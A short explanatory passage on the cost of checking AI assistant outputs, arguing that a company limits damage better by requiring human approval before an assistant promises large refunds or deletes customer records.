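Checking all 9,500 outputs would catch most of these disasters, but at 10 dollars each, the checks would cost more than they saved. The company would do better to limit the damage a single output can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before an AI assistant can promise a large refund or delete customer records. This works even for errors nobody foresaw, provided the company knows which actions are dangerous.
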